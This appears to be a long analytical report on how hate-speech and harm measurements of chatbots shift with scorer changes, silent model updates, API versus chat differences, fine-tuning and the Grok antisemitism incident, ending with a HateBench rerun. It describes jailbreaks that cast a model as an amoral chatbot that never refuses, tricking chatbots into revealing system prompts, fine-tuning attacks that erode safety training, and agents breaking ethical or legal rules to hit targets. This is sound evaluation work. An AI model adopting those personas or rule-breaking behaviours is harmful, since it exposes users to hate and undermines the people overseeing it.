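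The experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens, because it involved no real update. The noise was also larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They call its standard deviation of 0.02 small, but they added noise separately to each of 896 numbers, so the total noise was about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6 times as long as the original representation. They also report a collapse after adding the same small vector to every representation. This result is hard to explain, because that change should shift all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and hardly affect their ranking. Retesting the classifier after each model update is still sensible, and requires labelled texts.

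### Language models as judges

Many testers now use an LLM judge where they once used Perspective. A judge can read the whole conversation and apply a written policy, which solves two of Perspective's problems. To validate the judge, testers compare its labels with human labels on a sample of answers. The sample needs enough harmful answers to estimate how many the judge misses. If 1% of answers are hateful, a random sample of 500 contains only about five. If the judge catches around 80% of hateful answers, testers need about 250 of them to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

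Agreement between people is a natural standard for a judge's agreement with them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured both using Cohen's kappa. On a broad set of paired answers, the best judge's agreement with people was 0.753, compared with 0.920 between people. On graded answers to technical questions, the best judge reached 0.620, higher than the 0.562 between people. These tests concerned the quality of answers, and judging harm may be easier or harder.

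Language models are worse at labelling hate speech than one might expect. Selvaganapathy and Nasim, in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, had models label explicit and implicit hate while playing people with different political views. Models with strong safety training were right 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for models with little of it, and all of them had serious trouble with irony. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven leading systems and found that they treated the same hate speech inconsistently.

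A system with a good overall score can still be weak at detecting hate. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that supervise chatbots, gives detection rates for eleven categories, with 100 harmful examples in each. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b caught 99.4% of the examples on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only 74.6% of those in the category marked "HS", apparently hate speech. Llama Guard 4 caught 42.2% of the "HS" examples, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 85% at its strict setting. At those rates, if a model gave 20 hateful answers in 1,000, Llama Guard 4 would find about 8 of them and Qwen3Guard would find 17. Ignoring false alarms, a tester would report a failure rate of 0.8% using Llama Guard 4 or 1.7% using Qwen3Guard.

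Scorers miss some harmful content because their developers did not design them to detect it. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. Scorers also miss content because they rely on offensive words. One test item states that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Two small general-purpose models flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, which raised few false alarms overall, did not. A scorer chosen for its low false alarm rate can therefore miss politely worded hate.

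Giving a specialised scorer a different policy does not always help. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on posts with text and images, using the rules of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 did worse than the general model Meta built it from, even when its instructions were adapted to those rules. Training on one fixed list of harms seems to have made it less able to follow another. Ding, Li and colleagues observed in *FlexGuard* that moderation models also give inconsistent results when the standard becomes stricter or looser.

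Judges and people disagree partly because people disagree with each other. *PluriHarms* (Li et al., 2026) found that annotators' education and experience of toxic content help explain how harmful they consider a prompt. A judge validated on one group's labels may therefore be wrong by another group's standards. Reporting how many people called an answer harmful shows the extent of their disagreement, which a single majority label hides.

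Asking the same judge several times does little to reduce its errors. Repeated votes can steady a verdict that varies by chance, but they can't correct an error the judge makes every time. If a judge is right 80% of the time and three of its votes are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.7 between the errors of repeated votes by some judges, and above 0.9 for others. At a correlation of 0.7, the majority in this example is right only 80.5% of the time. Mixing judges from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

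### When the judge is replaced

Companies replace their language models far more often than Jigsaw replaced Perspective, and a judge can change without any action by its users. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of how compressing a model affects its biases, reports that its Gemini judge changed between two rounds of scoring and began to label the same answers differently. When a Claude judge scored 150 answers a second time, it repeated its decision on whether an answer was an endorsement in 95.3% of cases. The researchers made Claude their main judge, kept Gemini to a single version and rescored the comparisons that had mixed labels from before and after its change.

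In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied planned replacements of the judge model. They had older and newer versions of three open models grade the same machine learning research proposals. The proposals were harmless, but the experiment isolates the judge's effect because only the judge changed. The table gives the results for proposals that they had not selected for being sound or flawed.

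| Judge | Change in average grade, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Pairs with equal grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of the turnover at the top is noise, since a judge's grades also vary between runs of the same version. But Gemma's average grade hardly moved while more than a third of its top group changed, so comparing averages would have missed most of the effect. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same grade, so its grades were no longer informative. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of faults it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones.

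How a tester should respond to a new judge depends on how its grades differ from the old one's. Suppose the old judge grades the harmfulness of 1,000 answers from 1 to 5, and the tester counts 3 and above as harmful. The judge gives 30 answers a 3 and another 20 a 4 or 5, so the failure rate is 5%. If the new judge grades every answer one point lower, with a minimum of 1, the rate falls to 2%. Lowering the threshold to 2 restores the old result exactly. But if the new judge gives lower grades to hateful jokes and higher grades to slurs, changing the threshold cannot restore the old ranking, and the tester has to score all the old answers again. The tester should not use a new judge that gives nearly every answer the same grade.

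Newer judges are not reliably better either. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax on four sets of human judgements and found no significant improvement from one release to the next. On one set, the last release also reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. A tester who uses a judge to decide which of two models gave the more hateful answer should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

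### Keeping results comparable

The most direct fix is to use a scorer with downloadable weights and keep a copy of the exact version, which no company can retrain or switch off. Hartmann and colleagues recommend this for new projects, along with human labels where possible. They also want researchers to publish a judge's settings and instructions. The exact wording of the instructions can affect the grades. When Zhang and Yang rephrased theirs without changing the meaning, the new Mistral judge's grades became more varied, while its predecessor's stayed the same.

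The record should also cover verdicts that the program could not read. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program replaced an unreadable first verdict with a vote for answer A. If a harm test counts unreadable verdicts as "safe", a judge that refuses to discuss hateful text will lower the failure rate. Verdicts can be missing even for ordinary text. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell changes in a judge from changes in the system it grades, a content filter prevented the judge from scoring 3 of 1,498 general-purpose answers. A collection of hateful answers would probably trigger such a filter more often.

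A fixed scorer slowly goes out of date as language changes, so testers will eventually have to replace it. Other testers depend on a commercial service whose version they cannot keep constant. For benchmarks such as HELM, which keep adding models and score them with Perspective, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set of texts that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the scores change, the maintainers rescore the earlier models too. A control set is just as useful to testers who replace their own fixed scorer.

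Whether a control set reveals a change in the scorer depends on the texts it contains. Between 2020 and 2023, Perspective changed its label for nearly half of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that it had classed as toxic, but for only 0.3% of those it had classed as non-toxic. A control set of 300 random non-toxic prompts would have had a 41% chance of showing no changed label, whereas ten random toxic prompts would have had a more than 99% chance of showing at least one. A good control set therefore includes clearly harmful, borderline and harmless texts, along with their raw scores, which can change before any label does.

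To compare two versions of an LLM judge, the tester should first score the control set twice with the old version to see how much the labels vary by chance. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that checks whether the new version still separates the texts, then whether their order has changed by more than this chance variation, and finally whether all grades have shifted. The texts must resemble those in the real test, since the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals still distinguished good from bad when it reviewed computer code. People also need to label part of the set, because a difference between the versions does not show which is right.

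Stored outputs make it possible to repair a comparison after the scorer has changed. Suppose a tester reports a failure rate of 4% last year and 3% this year, but has switched to a new scorer in between. Rescoring last year's answers gives a different picture:

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's answers | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| This year's answers | no longer possible | 3.0% |

With the same scorer, the failure rate rose from 2.5% to 3%, so the apparent improvement came entirely from changing scorers. To make this comparison, the tester needs the full text of last year's prompts and answers, but not access to last year's model. A published percentage is not enough. Researchers who already have access to Perspective can use it to score old continuations from RealToxicityPrompts until December 31, 2026, and can run a different scorer on the same texts at any later date.

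## Models that change between tests

Testers can rescore last year's stored answers with a new scorer, but those answers are a guide to this year's product only if it has changed little. ChatGPT and Grok each pass a user's message through several parts rather than a single model, and the companies that run them can change any part without telling users.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A deployed chatbot combines the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the company puts before every conversation. A router may choose which of several models answers. Filters can block a request or an answer, tools such as web search bring in outside material, and a memory feature can bring in earlier conversations.

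Researchers usually test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts directly to a model. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they bypass much of the product.

| Part | How it can change under the same product name | Does an API test include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company retrains or replaces the model | Yes, if the API serves the same version as the product |
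| System prompt | The company edits the instructions | Only if the tester supplies a copy |
| Router | The company sends different messages to different models | No |
| Filters | The company retrains a filter or moves its threshold | Often not |
| Web search and other tools | The company changes the tools, or web pages change | Only if the tester switches on similar tools |
| Memory | The user's history grows | No |

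The system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed system to change. When GPT-5.4 Thinking operates a computer, its system prompt contains the rules on when it must ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI put them there partly so that it could update them quickly if it found a problem, but a bad instruction can reach users just as quickly.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's router moves sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and that researchers cannot test this at scale through the API. If the router moves hateful requests too, an API test of the fast model measures answers that users would not receive.

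Many companies build their chatbots on another company's model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how an auditor who cannot automate tests of such a chatbot can build a copy. The auditor extracts the system prompt, if necessary by tricking the chatbot into revealing it, and gives it to the same underlying model. The paper suggests Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, as a good candidate because its underlying model is publicly known. But a copy can behave differently from the original, so the auditor has to compare the two. The copy also goes out of date when the product moves to another model, and Khanmigo was already due to move from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o.

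### The API and the chat window compared

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat website between March and May 2026. Their program opened a new chat for every prompt, with memory switched off, and submitted each prompt to the API and the website within seconds. They also disabled web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. Across nine benchmarks, API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than website scores.

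None of the nine benchmarks measures hate speech, but BBQ comes closest by testing whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher on BBQ than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%). The API lead amounts to fewer than three of the 200 questions, so the reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap between the API and the chat window was larger on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, even when the moral roles are reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the chat window.

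Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. The average absolute gap between chat and API scores fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings did not help either. The researchers could not confirm that the chat and API versions used the same weights, so part of the gap may come from different models. Either way, the API scores did not reliably predict what chat users would see.

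Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the chat window and through the API, using model names that, according to OpenAI's documentation, are meant for evaluating the chat models. Research assistants graded each answer for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, and for protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as harmfully through the API as in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition. But the difference went in opposite directions for the two models, so a tester cannot convert an API result into a chat result by adding or subtracting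 a fixed amount.

### Changes under an unchanged name

OpenAI warned in its March 2026 safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and later with GPT-6 Astra, that its comparison scores for older models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch. It also said that its test results vary somewhat from run to run. A reader who finds two different scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore cannot tell whether the model changed or the results varied between runs.

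Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change. They based their study on SpiralBench, a test whose creator had run it on ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025, shortly after the model's launch. They repeated the test in early October with the same 14 opening prompts and the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. The model had shown about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in August, but by October protective behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor.

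The same dated version of GPT-5 graded both rounds, so a change in the scorer does not explain the reversal. A difference in the set-up is also unlikely, because ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between rounds. The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI had updated the model without changing its name. Users got a safer model, but anyone who relied on the August result would have thought it much less safe than it was.

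The results reported by Kirgis and colleagues show why every score should be dated and tests should be repeated, using methods that a later section covers. Their conclusion that changes to models between tests make safety testing "practically for naught" goes too far, since a repeated test revealed the change they report.

### The same prompts on successive releases

Companies announce major releases, so users know that the model is new, but it may not be as safe as the one it replaces. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested this in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* with eight models that accept both text and images.

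Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who try to make models misbehave, wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and the other half made the same requests in text alone. Ford and colleagues sent the prompts to four models through their APIs, and later to a newer model from each family. Each round produced 2,904 answers. Several people rated each answer from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 82,256 ratings.

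The table shows the failure rates, which Ford and colleagues call attack success rates.

| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

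Ford and colleagues report the overall changes as +8%, +10%, −7% and −5%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the rate rose by about 40% for the GPT models and roughly doubled for the Claude models.

Much of the change came from prompts with images. On text-only prompts, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o. Severity ratings followed the same pattern. In Ford and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a more harmful rating rose about fourfold from GPT-4o to GPT-5 for prompts with images but halved for text prompts. A tester who used only text would have concluded that GPT-5 was safer.

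The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. A refusal normally gets the lowest harm rating, while an answer that engages with the request gives raters more to object to. Some of the increase may therefore come from mildly harmful answers to prompts that the older models refused.

The contrast between the families is more reliable than the size of any single change. The first phase had 17 raters and the second had 12, and a stricter second group could have raised the rates by itself. But it would probably have raised them for all four families, and the rates for two families fell.

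The paper also contains conflicting figures for the first phase. The main text lists GPT-4o's success rates as 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, but the appendix lists them as 9% and 30%, the figures used above. The published changes are based on the appendix figures. With the main-text figures, the increase for the GPT models would be about 21 points instead of 8, and the improvement for Qwen would disappear.

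The prompts had no category for hate speech, so the study cannot show whether the newer models produce more of it. Research on AI agents supports its broader finding. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether models working as agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. The misconduct rate fell in five of nine successor models and rose in four. Only two of these changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases, of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

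### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Customers can also change a model. A business may fine-tune one, which means training it further on the business's own examples, such as customer service conversations. The developer ran its safety tests on the model's weights before this training.

Qi and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning a model on even harmless examples can weaken its safety training. Kaplan (2026) cites that result and newer work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to how a model represents information internally, and Nghiem and colleagues (2026) found that long training on harmless instructions made models more prone to sycophancy. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), cited by Ford and colleagues, used the effect in an attack that requires only ten harmless examples.

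This is likely because a model uses the same weights to refuse some requests and answer others. If every new example shows it being helpful, training adjusts those weights with nothing to preserve the refusals. Mixing some examples of refusals into the training data might help, but the business would still need to test the result.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Harmful advice changed the models' behaviour far more than correct advice did. A business that fine-tunes a model on clean data therefore faces less risk than one whose data contain bad examples, but it cannot assume that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

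One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and doing so hid most of the change in its behaviour. Even after training on data that were three-quarters harmful, it answered like a model trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned first. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training data rose. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a model could pass its safety test in one setting and be deployed in the other. Kaplan recommends testing models in both settings.

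### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

A change outside the model can have effects at least as serious. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter to Musk published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, adds that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times within an hour.

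A few days later, xAI published an explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and a web page titled *groks instructies* has a longer copy. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software around the model added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI tested these instructions and traced the behaviour to three of them. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, Grok went along with hateful posts in the same thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly. Engadget reports that some of its Nazi references were unprompted.

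At about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, after about 16 hours, xAI turned off Grok's replies. It then deleted the instructions and tested the system again on the kinds of threads that had caused the problem. According to xAI, the language model itself had not changed, and no other service that used it was affected. A hate speech benchmark run on that model through the API during those 16 hours would therefore have produced normal results.

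xAI says that it normally tests a new model by itself and then again as part of the complete chatbot, including the system prompt. The update reached users anyway, and xAI did not explain why its tests had failed to stop it.

In its statement, xAI wrote that it had noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of July 8 and begun to investigate. News reports describe a larger role for users. Users posted screenshots of Grok's replies, according to the BBC's *Musk's AI firm deletes posts after chatbot praises Hitler*. Reuters' *Musk’s AI firm deletes posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot* (2025) reports that xAI removed posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, an organisation that fights antisemitism. At the time, xAI also credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove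 Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Grok's replies were public, so thousands of people could see them. In a private chat, each user would have seen only their own conversation, and the pattern could have taken longer to emerge.

Outsiders cannot fully check xAI's account of the cause. PolitiFact points out that xAI had also changed Grok's published system prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Only xAI could run the experiments that would separate the effects of the two changes. On July 9 the company replaced the underlying model, Grok 3, with Grok 4, so an auditor who started that day would have tested a different system.

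In a similar incident in May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and afterwards published the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

A week after the July incident, web search caused another problem. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI gave this explanation in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) and said it had adjusted the prompts to correct the problem. A test of the same model a few weeks earlier could not have found this fault, because the meme did not yet exist.

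### Safer updates and pinned versions

Updates often make models safer. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the chat window, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, and that GPT-5.4 Thinking was slightly better again. Without quick updates, a company would also have to leave known faults in its chatbot.

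A new model can do worse than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did on threatening hate, so an old failure rate is not a safe upper limit for the new model. Progress on one kind of harm also does not guarantee progress on another. While OpenAI's models were getting better at resisting jailbreaks, the rate of misconduct in the test by Li and colleagues rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

Businesses that build on a model through the API can often avoid unannounced updates by choosing a pinned version, which is frozen under a dated name such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. They can then test its successor on their own prompts before they switch. This works well for businesses that do run those tests.

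Pinning a model version is much less useful to people who use a chatbot directly, because they cannot pin the whole product. Researchers who study what those people see have a similar problem. In the two studies, the API names that most closely matched ChatGPT's fast models were chatgpt-4o-latest, gpt-5-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, and a company can switch a name like these to a new model at any time.

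A dated model name fixes only the model. The business can still edit its system prompt or filters, and the web pages that a search tool finds will still change. Grok's July posts began without any change to the model, so pinning the model would not have prevented them.

A pinned model also keeps its faults, and its knowledge of slang becomes more outdated every month. A business that stays with one for a long time gets predictable behaviour but misses the safety improvements in later versions. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the newer version responds to the business's own prompts, which the business can test by running them on both versions while the old one is still available.

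## One hate speech benchmark run twice

The prompts, the scorer and the model often change at the same time, so it is hard to tell why a result has changed. HateBench, which tests how well detectors recognise hate speech written by language models, is a useful case for separating these causes because two separate teams have run it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) published the original as *HateBench*, and Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*.

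Both teams needed hateful text to test detectors, so they asked language models to write it and counted how often each model did. GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful answers in the original study and none in the rerun.

### The two set-ups

Both teams used six short requests. Three ask the model to say something good, something positive or simply something about a group, and three ask for something toxic, harmful or negative. The teams put each of 34 identity groups, such as Muslims, refugees or people with hearing impairments, into every request. They sent each resulting prompt three times plain and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which tell the model to play an amoral chatbot that never refuses and swears in every sentence. This gives 6 requests × 34 groups × 3 forms × 3 repeats = 1,836 answers per model.

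The original covered two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and four older models with downloadable weights: Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. The rerun added GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS from OpenAI and Mistral-Instruct from the French company Mistral. Much else changed too:

| Part | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and jailbreaks | Six requests, two jailbreaks | The same |
| Code that generates the answers | The original team's | Rewritten |
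| Labels | Three researchers | GPT-5-mini as judge, with 900 answers checked by hand |
| Detector thresholds | Not stated in the paper | Chosen to give the highest F1 |
| F1 | Averaged over hateful and harmless texts | For hateful texts only |

In both runs, each answer got one of three labels: hateful, not hateful, or "not applicable" if the model declined to answer. The table gives the original count first, then the rerun's.

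| Model | Hateful | Not hateful | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 → 455 | 422 → 338 | 335 → 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 → 0 | 726 → 699 | 789 → 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 → 874 | 440 → 761 | 693 → 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 → 873 | 820 → 852 | 339 → 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 → 857 | 966 → 971 | 319 → 8 |
| OPT | 310 → 742 | 823 → 1,070 | 703 → 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
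| Mistral-Instruct | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

The rerun prints GPT-4's original count of hateful answers as 312, but only 321 fits the original paper's total.

### Unchanged models as a control

Becker and colleagues conclude that newer models have safeguards against such requests. The fall in the GPT counts seems to support this, but the four open models' hateful answers rose by 49% in total, from 2,241 to 3,346. Both papers list the same downloaded versions of these models. If the weights were the same, a difference in procedure must have caused the increase.

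Chance cannot explain the increases. Both runs used the same prompts, so the only source of chance variation is randomness in the answers, and even the smallest increase, 171 for Vicuna, is more than five times its standard error. The increases range from 24% for Vicuna to 139% for OPT, so no single factor can correct the GPT counts.

Some of the difference arose when the models wrote their answers. Dolly2's median answer grew from 97 to 184 words, although both teams set the same maximum length of 256 tokens. That is roughly 190 words, so in the rerun Dolly2 seems to have usually written until it reached the limit. Becker and colleagues had to write their own code because the published materials did not include the original code. A small difference in the code, such as a missing stop signal, could have made the answers longer, and a longer answer has more room for a hateful sentence.

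The share of the four models' answers labelled "not applicable" also fell, from 28% to 5%. OPT's count fell from 703 to 24. Meta released OPT as a plain text-continuation model without training it to refuse, so 703 refusals is surprisingly high. The original labellers may also have used the label for empty or incoherent text. Becker and colleagues could not check this because the original team did not publish the answers it had labelled "not applicable".

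The new judge applied the refusal label somewhat too rarely, but this explains little of the fall. Among the 900 answers checked by hand, it missed 34 refusals, 17 of them from GPT-4. That leaves at most 17 among the 400 answers from the four open models, which would account for at most about 4 percentage points of the 23-point fall.

### What the judge added

Becker and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini on the original texts, which already had human labels. Its labels matched the human ones on 86.4% of the texts. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and missed 299 hateful ones, which raised the count of hateful texts from 3,641 to 4,090.

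The overall result changes direction when the same judge scores both runs. The six original models together wrote 3,641 hateful answers in the first run by human count and 3,801 in the second by the judge's count, an increase of 4%. By the judge's count for both runs, the total falls by 7%, from 4,090 to 3,801. This comparison is still imperfect, because the judge did not score the 3,178 answers that the original team had set aside as "not applicable", and it might have classified some of those as hateful.

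The judge's instructions may have caused some of its false alarms. They include the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which requires an attack to concern a person's or group's identity. But two of their four examples of hate are insults that mention no group at all. A judge that follows these examples will label some ordinary abuse as hate speech.

The disagreement also varied widely between source models. The judge's labels differed from the human labels on 6.2% of the texts from GPT-3.5, 7.0% of those from Vicuna and 28.9% of those from OPT, which is about 327 OPT texts. If all of these were false positives, the judge would have counted 637 hateful texts where people had counted 310. If the judge's errors on OPT texts had the same mix of false positives and false negatives as its errors overall, it would have counted about 450. Switching to the judge could therefore account for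 a third to three-quarters of OPT's rise from 310 to 742.

The judge was even less reliable on the new OPT texts. In a sample of 100, its labels differed from a human check on 36, mostly because it had called harmless text hateful. If such false alarms outnumbered missed hate by 24 in that sample, human labellers would have found no more hateful answers from OPT in the rerun than in the original. For Vicuna, the judge disagreed with people on only about 80 of the original texts, too few to explain 171 more hateful answers, so the way the answers were generated must have mattered.

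People also found OPT's texts hard to label. The original team's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as Cohen's kappa, was 0.610 for OPT and 0.714 for Dolly2, but at least 0.910 for each of the other models. Some of the judge's apparent errors on OPT may therefore be matters of opinion. This doesn't explain its results on GPT-4, where the labellers' alpha was 0.961 and the judge still disagreed with them on 16.7% of the texts.

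The judge's accuracy also varied by target. Its F1 was 0.959 on texts about Christians but 0.754 on texts about Asian people and 0.761 on texts about Black people. A comparison of how much hate each group receives could easily reflect these differences in accuracy.

On the new texts, the judge agreed with people 87.6% of the time, but two of the nine models inflated this figure. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS refused most requests, and the judge agreed with people on all 200 of their sampled answers. On the other 700, agreement was 84%. Across all the new answers, the judge failed to return a valid label for 124. One of the researchers labelled these by hand and found 70 hateful.

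### Why GPT-4 fell to zero

The judge's errors cannot explain why GPT-4 had zero hateful answers in the second run. Even if every disagreement on the original GPT-4 texts had been a hateful text that the judge missed, it would still have recognised about 146 of the 321 hateful texts. GPT-4 answered differently in the second run, and refusals replaced the hateful answers almost one for one.

A newer version of the model may not explain the difference. The original paper names its models as "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4-turbo", without dates. The rerun used the same names and lists the versions behind them as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. According to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2024), "gpt-4-turbo" already referred to that dated version when OpenAI made GPT-4 Turbo generally available in April 2024. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-4 Turbo*, still lists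 that version under the name. If Shen and colleagues used the model they name, both teams probably tested the same GPT-4.

OpenAI may have added a filter outside the model, or changed the model despite the fixed date. The rewritten code may have passed the jailbreaks to GPT-4 in a different form, such as a user message instead of a system prompt. The original team may also have used an earlier preview version and named it imprecisely. The published evidence does not establish which of these happened, so it does not show that OpenAI improved GPT-4's safety training between the two runs. A version change is more plausible for GPT-3.5, because its undated name pointed to an older version until early 2024.

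The counts also depend on just two jailbreaks, and Becker and colleagues found that only one of them still worked on GPT-3.5. Each jailbreak accounts for 612 answers per model, and GPT-3.5 gave 624 fewer hateful answers than before, so the failure of one jailbreak could explain nearly all of the drop. The jailbreaks also produce hateful answers to harmless requests. Only 918 of each model's prompts asked for something toxic, harmful or negative, so at least 161 of GPT-3.5's original 1,079 hateful answers were replies to friendly or neutral requests.

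GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS may be reacting to the jailbreaks more than to the hateful requests inside them. Each gave about 315 harmless answers and refused nearly everything else. There were 306 friendly or neutral requests without a jailbreak, so the results are consistent with the models answering those and refusing almost every jailbroken prompt, even those asking for something good about a group. Refusing this way is safe, but it is weak evidence of how the models would treat a hateful request in less suspicious wording.

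Zero hateful answers out of 1,836 puts an upper bound of 0.16% on the rate of hateful answers if the answers are independent, but about 15% if each of the 18 combinations of request and condition counts as a single test. Both bounds apply only to requests of this kind. Newer models do not always have better safeguards, since Mistral-Instruct gave hateful answers to 68% of the prompts and is newer than the four older open models.

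### How the detectors did

The detector results are easier to compare because both teams ran detectors on the same original texts with the same human labels. The table gives F1 scores for three of the detectors, including TweetHate, a model trained on tweets.

| Detector | GPT-3.5 texts, original | GPT-4 texts, original | GPT-3.5 texts, rerun | GPT-4 texts, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.933 | 0.613 |
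| OpenAI's text-moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.940 | 0.673 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.909 | 0.746 |

Every detector that both teams tested did worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's in both runs. The rerun exaggerates the gap because it reports F1 for the hateful class only, and that score rises with the share of texts that are hateful. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts are hateful, compared with 31% of the GPT-4 texts.

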